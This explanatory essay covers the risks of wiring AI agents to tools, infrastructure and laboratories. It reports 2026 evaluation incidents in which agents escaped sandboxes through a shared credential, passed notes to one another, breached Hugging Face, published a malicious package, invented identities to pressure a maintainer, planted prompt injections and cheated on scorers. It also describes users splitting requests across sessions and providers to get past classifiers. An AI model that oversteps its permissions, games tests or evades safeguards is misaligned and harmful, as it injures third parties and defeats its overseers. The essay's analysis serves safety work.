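# The Risks of Connecting AI Tools to Weapons, Infrastructure and Laboratories

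## What is being connected, and what makes a domain dangerous

An AI system that is harmless by itself can contribute to serious harm once people connect it to other tools or machinery. A language model, for instance, only produces text, but a program around it can turn that text into a payment, a new setting for a water pump or an order to a laboratory robot. The quality of the text then matters much more. How much harm is possible depends on the model, the connections, who controls them and what they connect the model to.

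### Components, connections and agents

An *AI component* is a model, or a tool built on a model, that does one job and that developers can join to other software. Examples are a spam filter and a program that looks for tanks in satellite images. A *connection* is any link through which a component receives data from another system or acts on that system.

A user asks an office assistant built on a language model whether she is free on Thursday. The model cannot open her calendar, but its developers have given it a list of tools with descriptions, so it responds with a *tool call*, a short structured request containing the calendar tool's name and the date. Ordinary software receives the request, logs in to the calendar with the user's credentials, fetches the entries and adds them to the model's input text. The model then writes its answer. Because the tool only reads data, the worst result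 is a wrong answer and perhaps a missed meeting.

Now the developers add a second tool, which sends mail. The user types, "Move my Thursday meetings to next week and tell everyone." The model looks up the meetings, writes to the participants, reads their replies and proposes new times. It is now an *agent*, a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools without approval of each step. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes agents as systems that plan and carry out tasks through tools, programming interfaces and other models. The model itself hasn't changed, but it has more *authority*, meaning the set of actions that its credentials and connections let it carry out. The two tools also interact, because anyone who can add a calendar entry now has some influence over the mail the assistant sends.

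Agency comes in degrees. A model is closer to a drafting aid when the user has to press "send" on every message, even if the model and its tools are otherwise the same. A connection can also be dangerous without an agent. An image classifier makes no plans, but an engineer could wire its output directly to a gun's firing circuit.

### Severity, irreversibility and speed

Most connections resemble the one between a calendar and a mailbox, where most mistakes require only an apology. A *dangerous domain* is a field in which one wrong action can cause mass harm or be impossible to undo. It helps to consider three properties separately. Severity is how many people the worst plausible action could injure or kill. Irreversibility is how hard it is to restore the earlier state. Speed is how soon the harm follows the action, which determines whether a person could notice and step in.

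| Domain | Severity | Irreversibility | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | From a single death to many millions with nuclear weapons | Complete once a weapon has struck | Seconds in air defence, about half an hour for an intercontinental missile |
| Infrastructure | Loss of power or water across a region, with deaths mostly indirect | Mixed: operators can restore a supply that was switched off, but a destroyed large transformer can take months to replace | Fractions of a second for an electrical fault, often hours for water treatment |
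| Laboratories | Small for most experiments, possibly global for a pathogen that spreads between people | Close to complete after such a pathogen escapes | Days or weeks of preparation, then uncontrolled spread |

A domain can rank high on one of these properties and low on another, which affects which safeguards can work. Laboratory work is slow because somebody must order materials, grow cultures and check results, and at each step another person has a chance to object. An electrical fault happens too fast for anyone to step in, so grid operators rely on automatic protection. Email is fast and hard to take back, but it is not considered a dangerous domain because the severity of harm is low.

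Risk also varies between actions within a domain. A model that drafts the holiday rota at a power station is connected to infrastructure only trivially, but a model that can open circuit breakers has a worrying connection. Readers can therefore infer little about risk from a label such as "AI in the power grid" without knowing which actions the component can carry out.

### Two routes to harm

Harm can come from a person who wants to do damage and uses tools that work exactly as their makers intended. It can also come from a faulty connection when nobody wants any damage. For example, a component may have more authority than its task requires, or it may feed a machine whose designers assumed that a human would look at the output first. The Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* says that integrating AI into complex systems will create risks "even without misuse by specific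 bad actors", and gives nuclear command and control as its example.

Misuse and wrong connections call for different remedies. A provider can reduce misuse by checking who its users are and what they request. Those checks do little about a wrong connection, where the user is honest, so preventing it is up to engineers and whoever approves the design. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* concludes that no single strategy will suffice against misuse and that some dangers call for seemingly contradictory measures, such as terrorism and the spread of surveillance beyond its original purpose. It ranks war as the largest threat it considers, because war combines high severity with plausible paths to large-scale damage. That ranking is a judgement based on history and foreseeable technology, not a measurement.

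*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an earlier, finer scheme that sorts catastrophes by the maturity of the AI and by whose agency is involved: a human's, the AI's, that of two or many interacting agents, or nobody's. Misuse falls under human agency, and wrong connections mostly fall under "many" or "nobody". An AI pursuing its own aim would be a further case, though its power to do damage would still come largely from authority that people had given it or that it had acquired. These cases also overlap, as when an attacker exploits a connection that someone else set up carelessly.

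When several automated systems are involved, the results can also include escalation and turbulence. *Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, one side's software classifies a patrol as an attack, the other side's software detects the response, and both sides move to a higher state of readiness. *Turbulence* means rapid swings or spreading failures that interacting systems produce without any operator intending them, as when trading programs react to one another's sales. Unlike escalation, it doesn't require adversaries. Either can arise when systems react to one another in a loop, and whether a disturbance grows or dies out depends on how much each pass round the loop amplifies it.

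### Many services instead of one agent

The question of what people might assemble from separate AI tools owes much to an argument about what form advanced AI will take. Until the late 2010s, writers on advanced AI mostly pictured a single agent with general abilities and goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative he called comprehensive AI services. Developers would go on building systems for particular tasks, each with limited resources and a limited time to finish, and would combine them to cover ever more of what people do. A self-driving car with a conversational interface, for example, already contains separate components for vision, planning and speech. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of the report, summarized the idea as the possibility that future AI will resemble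 current AI, only better.

Drexler saw safety advantages in organising AI as separate services. A translation service needs no aim beyond translating the next piece of text, however much it has learned about the world. Services can compete with and criticise one another, and a client can consult several, so a collection of them need not behave like one agent with one purpose. Humans can decide how to divide a large task.

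Drexler titled his fourteenth chapter "The AI-services model brings ample risks". He argued that services are neutral as to their use, and that access to advanced ones could strengthen bad actors in ways both expected and unimagined, although the same technology might help to detect and stop them. A service that helps one person may threaten another, as in military security, and he expected some services to harm the people who welcome them. Somebody could also use the services to build the kind of general, autonomous agent that the model was meant to make unnecessary. The chapter ends with the concern that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that no designer intended. Because Drexler saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, he asked for research on how to design stable and transparent combinations, and on which combinations might start to behave like agents. The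 chapter is brief and does not estimate how likely these dangers are.

Two responses from January 2019 examined whether people could assemble publicly available AI services into an agent. In the largely sympathetic *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey (2019) presumed that the services would not be general and powerful enough for random people to do this, and remarked that a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover do not sound dangerous together. He expected the people in charge of riskier services, such as those capable of strategic planning, to restrict access. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations will develop powerful AI well before anyone else has AI of equal power, which he counted among the weakest parts of the analysis. He had doubts because Drexler's estimates of computing power implied that existing supercomputers already had roughly the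 raw capacity of a human brain, so a wider range of groups might succeed. McCluskey was about 50 per cent confident that the services approach plus ordinary vigilance would avert a global catastrophe.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, was more sceptical, and argued that the danger lies in whatever combines the services. Even if every service is bounded and harmless, something still has to select services for a new task, allocate work among them and monitor a plan that may run for months. That overseer needs broad knowledge of the world and the ability to plan far ahead, and if it has goals, it can use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the overseer out of bounded services too. The dispute then depends on whether such an overseer could compete with a unified system. Ngo doubted that it could, because many tasks do not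 split cleanly into parts, and an interface that humans can understand may perform worse than one that a system learns for itself.

His other objection was that once a chief executive can't improve on one system's strategic advice or another's execution, the firm has little reason to keep the executive. The separate tools then merge into a system with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous. The model looked safe in large part because humans made decisions between the services, but competitors will want to remove those decisions to cut costs. Ngo still thought a superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent.

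Language models then upset some of the assumptions on both sides. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, criticised Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had given him the impression that each task would get its own model, trained from scratch. A commenter on Barnett's post went further and saw a trend towards one huge unified system. Drexler reviewed his own forecasts in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He admitted that he had expected specialised systems and that general agents now looked more directly accessible than he had thought. He wrote that language models had made the risks in his fourteenth chapter "more concrete and urgent". In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he maintained that development had nonetheless gone in the direction he predicted,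 with systems of many components now dominant and their orchestration central.

Both descriptions are partly right. One general model can sit inside thousands of products, each with its own tools and permissions. This arrangement is less reassuring for the safety of connections than the one Drexler first described, because the model that reads a calendar can also write code or plan a campaign, and its limits come mostly from training and the surrounding software.

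In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published two scenarios for 2035 by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. One of them, "Tool AI", revives the hope of getting AI's benefits without agents. It imagines powerful, controllable systems with limited agency that assist people instead of acting autonomously, and that deliver many of the benefits others expect from artificial general intelligence. *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios for critique and describes them as "not predictions or endorsements". Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. In the discussion under the announcement, a reader pointed out that a permanent ban on agents had found almost no support in his own surveys. The reply was that people did mostly regard Tool AI as an interim solution that keeps open the option of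 building more later.

Limiting an AI tool's agency would help with one part of the problem, because a tool that acts only on instructions will not extend its own task. But a malicious user who does the planning can still use it, and its recommendations can still go straight into a machine if someone has built the link that way.

### Accidents that no single fault explains

Sociologists were arguing about coupled systems long before anyone worried about coupled AI services. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow generalised from his main case, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A relief valve at the plant had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Workers had earlier left valves shut on the backup water supply. Operators misread a high water level in one vessel and cut back the emergency cooling.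 Each fault was minor and familiar, but together they led to a partial meltdown.

Perrow argued that such accidents require two conditions. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see or understand at the time. Typical sources are components that serve two functions and instruments that measure something only indirectly. *Tight coupling* means that parts are linked so directly that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene, with no spare time or stock to absorb it and no substitute available. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to respond when something unexpected happens. Engineers can foresee how a dam might fail and prepare for it because a dam, though tightly coupled, is fairly simple. Perrow called accidents in systems that meet both conditions "normal",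 meaning that they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Perrow also argued that complex systems need operators on the spot who are free to improvise, because no manual covers unexpected interactions. Tightly coupled systems leave no time to improvise, so they need central control and drilled responses. He thought an organisation could not do both, and recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons altogether.

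A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow with case studies. They studied air traffic control, the operation of a nuclear plant and flight operations on American aircraft carriers, all of which were hazardous but had far fewer serious accidents than one might expect. On the carriers, they found that rank governed routine work, but when operations sped up, decisions went to whoever knew the task best, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Several people watched the same hazard. Crews trained constantly, and commanders did not punish sailors who reported their own mistakes. The researchers called these *high-reliability organisations*. They seemed to combine central discipline with local discretion, which Perrow had considered impossible.

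The dispute has never been fully settled. Perrow's defenders object that the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and generous budgets, and that air traffic control has slack, since controllers can keep aircraft waiting. His critics answer that his theory is hard to refute, because any accident confirms it and a safe decade can be explained by saying that the accident has yet to come. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two schools against the history of American nuclear weapons and concluded that the record of near-accidents fitted Perrow's theory better.

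An AI component can push a system towards both of Perrow's conditions. It tightens coupling when it replaces a person whose slowness had served as a buffer. It adds complexity when the same model works in several places, because one flaw can then appear in all of them at once. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but comparatively simple. That classification would be harder to defend for grids run by controllers that learn and that respond to prices, weather and one another. The Berkeley findings offer some hope that a capable organisation could cope, but they come from crews with long practice on equipment whose behaviour they knew well. An operator whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months would probably struggle to build that knowledge.

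## How a wrong connection gives a model authority nobody intended

People who install an AI component often don't fully know what it can do, because its access depends on accounts, keys and network routes that other people set up, sometimes years earlier and for other purposes. This differs from the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread their instruments but knew which valves they could open.

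### From a line of text to an action

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy up a customer database, and the model responds with a tool call to delete the records from a range of dates. Nothing outside the program has changed yet. The software around the model, called the *harness*, then checks that the request has the right form and attaches a *credential*, such as a password or digital key, that identifies an account to the database. The database deletes the records after checking that the credential is genuine and that the account may delete them.

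Developers may build an assistant to report sales figures and tell it never to delete anything, yet give it a database account with permission to delete. The instruction makes the model less likely to request a deletion, but the database never receives that instruction or the user's question. It checks only the account's permissions, so it will carry out any deletion the model requests.

If a machine obeys any command that arrives on its network, anything that can reach the network has authority over it. An agent's authority can also grow during a task. If an agent can browse the web and finds a working password that somebody posted by mistake, it can do whatever the password's owner can do, even though nobody gave it the account.

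Stein (2026) similarly argues in *How are AI agents used?* that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether the misbehaviour does any damage. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, cites agents that deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. They could do this because their tools allowed irreversible actions.

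### How authority comes to serve the wrong end

The classic description of this problem is "The Confused Deputy" (1988), in which the programmer Norm Hardy recalled an incident on a commercial computer system with many users. The system's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

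A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An AI office assistant becomes one if it serves all staff through a single account that can open the personnel files. A trainee could then ask what colleagues earn, and the assistant would look it up. This can happen even if the model understands the request perfectly, because the file server checks the assistant's rights and has no way to check the trainee's.

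*Inherited credentials* are a second route. A coding assistant that an engineer starts on her own computer usually runs with her logins, including those for systems unrelated to the day's work. An installer may also reuse an account from an old backup job because a new one would take a week to approve. In both cases the AI tool receives authority that nobody chose to give it. When several agents share one credential, it is also hard to tell from the logs which one did what.

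The third route is *prompt injection*, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. Conventional software can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives its developers' instructions, the user's request and a retrieved web page as one sequence of text, and has to infer which parts to obey. Training makes this inference more reliable, but not certain. As Stein observes, an agent is more likely to encounter manipulative instructions when it has access to the open web, and can act on them only if it has tools. An injected instruction can turn the agent into a confused deputy, because the agent then uses someone else's credentials to do what a stranger wrote.

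### A pump and a mailbox

Imagine a water utility that buys a maintenance assistant. The assistant reads the supplier mailbox, searches the equipment manuals and writes work orders for the technicians. It can also change the pressure setting of a pump, which the utility added after the night shift complained about driving to the pump house for small adjustments. The control software offered only one kind of remote login, so the installer used the shift supervisor's, which covers every pump in the network.

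One evening a message arrives that looks like a service notice. According to the message, a seal in this type of pump wears out early, and customers should lower the pressure to a stated value until new parts arrive. The assistant matches the notice to a pump in the manuals and lowers the setting. The control software accepts the change because the login is valid and the value is within the permitted range, and pressure drops across part of the town.

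The sender may have been a saboteur or, equally, the real supplier writing in good faith about a pump the utility doesn't own. Either way, the case involves all three routes. The assistant treated a message as an instruction, used rights that the sender lacked, and got those rights from a supervisor's login that was much too broad for the job.

The four connections (mail, manuals, work orders and the pump setting) make six pairs, and most of them are tolerable. A model with access to mail and manuals can give an employee a bad answer. With mail and work orders, it can send a technician on a pointless trip, but the technician reads the order first and may notice that something is wrong. With manuals and the pump setting, it can misread a table and make a wrong adjustment, which is a real risk, but one a stranger can't trigger at will. The hazard comes from combining mail with the pump setting,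 because anyone who knows the mail address can then influence the water supply. Removing either connection, or requiring an operator to confirm each change, would close this direct path.

Indirect paths are easier to miss. If the assistant rereads its open work orders, a false notice that led to an order can still affect the pump a day later. If staff file suppliers' attachments in the manual library, that library also contains outside text. To find out who can influence the pump, an engineer therefore has to trace where every text the assistant reads could have come from. In many organisations nobody has that job. The IT department approves access to the mailbox, the operations department approves access to the pump, and each decision looks reasonable to the people who make it.

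### How many tools can act

A utility's private connector would not appear in any public register, but much of the market for agent tools is visible. Developers publish many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024 for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein collected servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, covering November 2024 to February 2026. After removing duplicates and unrelated code from 73,338 candidates, he had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

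A language model then sorted the tools into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools (which change something outside the agent). Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label in 81 per cent of cases. Stein estimated use from monthly download counts for the 3,854 servers that had them.

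Action tools made up 36 per cent of the tools on offer, but their share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the sixteen months. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are hard to assess in advance because a browser tool has whatever authority each website grants the logged-in account.

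High-stakes tools were rarer. Stein rated stakes using an American government survey in which employees judge how much their decisions affect others. Most action tools served occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance stood out, with the number of servers able to make payments rising from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Other high-stakes tools managed medication, filed taxes, drafted legal documents and navigated drones. Tools for high-stakes occupations mostly handled the less critical tasks in those jobs. Medical tools, for example, might process images but not authorise prescriptions. The remaining group, which included industry, healthcare, logistics and public safety, accounted for about 5 per cent of tools and under 1 per cent of downloads.

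These numbers are better evidence of the direction of a trend than of its size. A download shows only that someone installed a server, but the method counts it as one use of every tool on that server. A popular server with many action tools therefore raises their share even if agents seldom call them. The figures also leave out private tools, which likely include connections to plants and hospitals, so Stein treats his results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

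### Agents on real systems in 2026

In 2026 several organisations found that AI agents had acted on real systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, with its usual safeguards switched off, to find out what it can do. The agent typically has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag.

The largest case began at OpenAI, whose agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could still use Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages, which could fetch them from the internet. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same Artifactory credential. In May, agents in separate training runs began using that credential to leave notes for one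 another there, without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through Artifactory.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's technical report also describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

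The agents then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, obtained more credentials and copied four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

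Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. The company did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access and 54 days after they first obtained it. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and made this public the next day.

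Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, meant to stop a single compromised service from giving access to the internet. It also began to require automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

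OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

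In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude then used that company's credentials to go further. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

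Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The earliest had happened about three months before, in April, and the two victims Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August a much larger search found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic traced all four incidents to the same misconfiguration.

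The problem extended beyond Anthropic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledged that the test with the problematic company name had affected several unnamed customers. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator caused its own case, which involved a Muse Spark model. Irregular said this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It found detection difficult because an agent that is supposed to attack always looks suspicious. The firm has disabled the test and expanded manual review, and it plans to check invented names against real domains before each run.

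*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's changes. A new monitor blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment and alerts a person. Before each test, outside evaluators must verify that the sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if someone has left the connection on, while a statement that there is no connection would be false.

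AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute intentionally gave agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it. It ran one evaluation 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. An agent also attempted prompt injection by planting instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. AISI found no resulting harm.

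The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on the morning of the 28th, and staff ended every run within an hour. The institute is now building finer network controls for these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. Internet access will require a specific justification.

### Rogue models or negligent engineering

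Much of this looks like ordinary carelessness. Somebody left a connection open, many workloads shared a credential, and staff let a run continue after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the signals that OpenAI had missed or not acted on. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the breach mainly to exposed credentials and recommends old remedies, namely isolation, short-lived credentials and least privilege, which means giving a component only the authority its task requires. Other companies had been careless too. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by the technology chief of Modal, a cloud provider that the agents also used, that one of its customers had let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes.

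The victims did not describe the agent as hostile either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, though The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about liability and disclosure. Anthropic first judged its own incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its training to act as people intend.

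Anthropic revised that verdict about a month later, on 31 August. It still blamed its operational security, but added two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet was real, and then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Opus 4.7 had continued in all four of its runs after its reasoning identified the target as real. The research model had stopped at that point, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

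OpenAI was blunter, calling its models' actions misaligned with their tasks at the start of its August report. Some agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but continued anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission. Others read the same board and refused to take part. The attack did not help with the test. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct flag by cheating, and continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

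Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more frequent during a training run for its research model, and that training had rewarded some of them. Anthropic tested the idea directly by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then placing it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the incidents, although another language model simulated the results of every action.

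AISI's runs also allow a rough comparison between the models, because every agent had the same open connection. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The numbers are small, and the runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. Still, the gap is hard to explain by the connection alone. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they looked impossible to solve within the rules, but similar behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed.

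The instructions and software around a model also made a large difference. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with those that ChatGPT users get, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. Both findings come from OpenAI itself, and every company involved has an interest in how the public divides the blame. Irregular, which builds test environments, maintained that its incident showed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour.

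"Rogue" is a poor description if it means that a model pursued a purpose unrelated to its work. Anthropic found no sign of that in its three July cases, and the agents at OpenAI were cheating to pass a test. "Negligent engineering" is accurate but incomplete, because the same open connection led to very different conduct depending on the model and its training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. The researchers are probably right about laboratories that have to test powerful models at full strength. A water utility has an easier choice because it can keep its AI assistant disconnected from the pump controls.

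## Misuse by combining separate tools, and limits on who may use them

A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Anthropic's model Claude for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents. These are ordinary business documents, but they supported a scheme to buy European goods with military uses through intermediaries in China and hide where the goods were going. Anthropic describes the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because each request looked mundane.

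Every tool worked as intended, and the user carried the results from one step to the next. Nobody had made a wiring mistake like the installer's at the imagined water utility.

### Why checks on single tools miss harm

Many safeguards on AI models judge one request or one conversation at a time. A *classifier*, a separate program that scans requests and answers for forbidden content, can recognise an explicit request for a weapon. It has much less evidence of misuse when somebody splits the task and asks only for parts that have innocent uses, because only the user knows what the parts are for.

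Some users split a task across many sessions so that no single one reveals its purpose. A cell in northern Yemen did this when it used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

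Some users split their requests between AI companies. One platform gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its developer added a mechanism that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. The developer presented this mechanism as a remedy for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the later code for it. With this setup, each AI company sees only the requests sent to its own model.

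*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed, using models available at the time, that people can combine models to produce harmful results that no single model would give them, so testing each model alone is not enough.

A provider can work out part of what a user is doing by examining the account's whole history. Anthropic argues that requests that look harmless on their own can show clear warning signs when analysts read them together. This only works if the provider keeps the conversations, and the platform for life scientists had used a service that stored none. Even a complete history omits what the user does with another company's tools or by hand in a laboratory.

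### A planner, a designer and a laboratory

Laboratories are the main case because three kinds of AI and automation can now be used together there. A language model can search the literature, compare methods, plan an experiment and write the code to analyse the results. A *biological design model*, which learns from data such as protein or DNA sequences, proposes molecules likely to have a requested property. An automated laboratory mixes the samples, incubates them and measures the outcome, and some take orders over the internet.

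Combined tools can cover each other's weaknesses. According to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), language models had trouble with chemistry problems, so the researchers connected GPT-4 to 18 tools designed by experts. The resulting agent, ChemCrow, planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) describes a similar system, Coscientist, in which GPT-4 planned chemical experiments and ran them using search, coding and automation tools. In both systems, much of the new ability came from connecting the model to the tools.

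*GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a larger demonstration that followed in February 2026, in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a remotely operated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals, without growing living cells. Small changes to the many ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict, so progress depends on trying very many mixtures.

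GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next batch. Over six rounds the system ran more than 36,000 reactions. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to bring the cost of the protein 40 per cent below the best earlier result. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports 27 per cent more protein per litre.

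Before any experiment ran, software checked that the robots could physically carry it out. This screened out designs that looked plausible in text but would fail on the machine. Such a check does not assess an experiment's purpose, so it would pass a harmful experiment as readily as a useful one if the robots could perform both.

According to the paper, the automated system designed the experiments, ran them and interpreted the data. People still handled the reagents and improved the protocols, and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory work needs experienced operators. The trade journalist Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also cautioned against crediting AI alone with the gains. OpenAI and Ginkgo tried only one protein in one production system, which suits robots well because its reactions involve no living cells and give results the same day.

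Automation of this kind removes one bottleneck, the time it takes to try many variants, but somebody still has to obtain the materials, keep equipment working and notice when a result is an artefact. A design model's proposals are guesses until somebody makes and tests them, and a molecule that works in a small plate may not work at a larger scale. Work with dangerous organisms also requires containment, which few laboratories have.

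### How much language models help novices

*Uplift* is how much more people can do with AI than without it. Exam results are a poor measure of it. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, but a person given the correct answers may still lack the practical skill to carry out the procedures, such as keeping cells alive.

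*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test uplift directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Five tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had a stocked laboratory and a list of objectives, but no protocols and no teaching apart from safety and a short course on using language models. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

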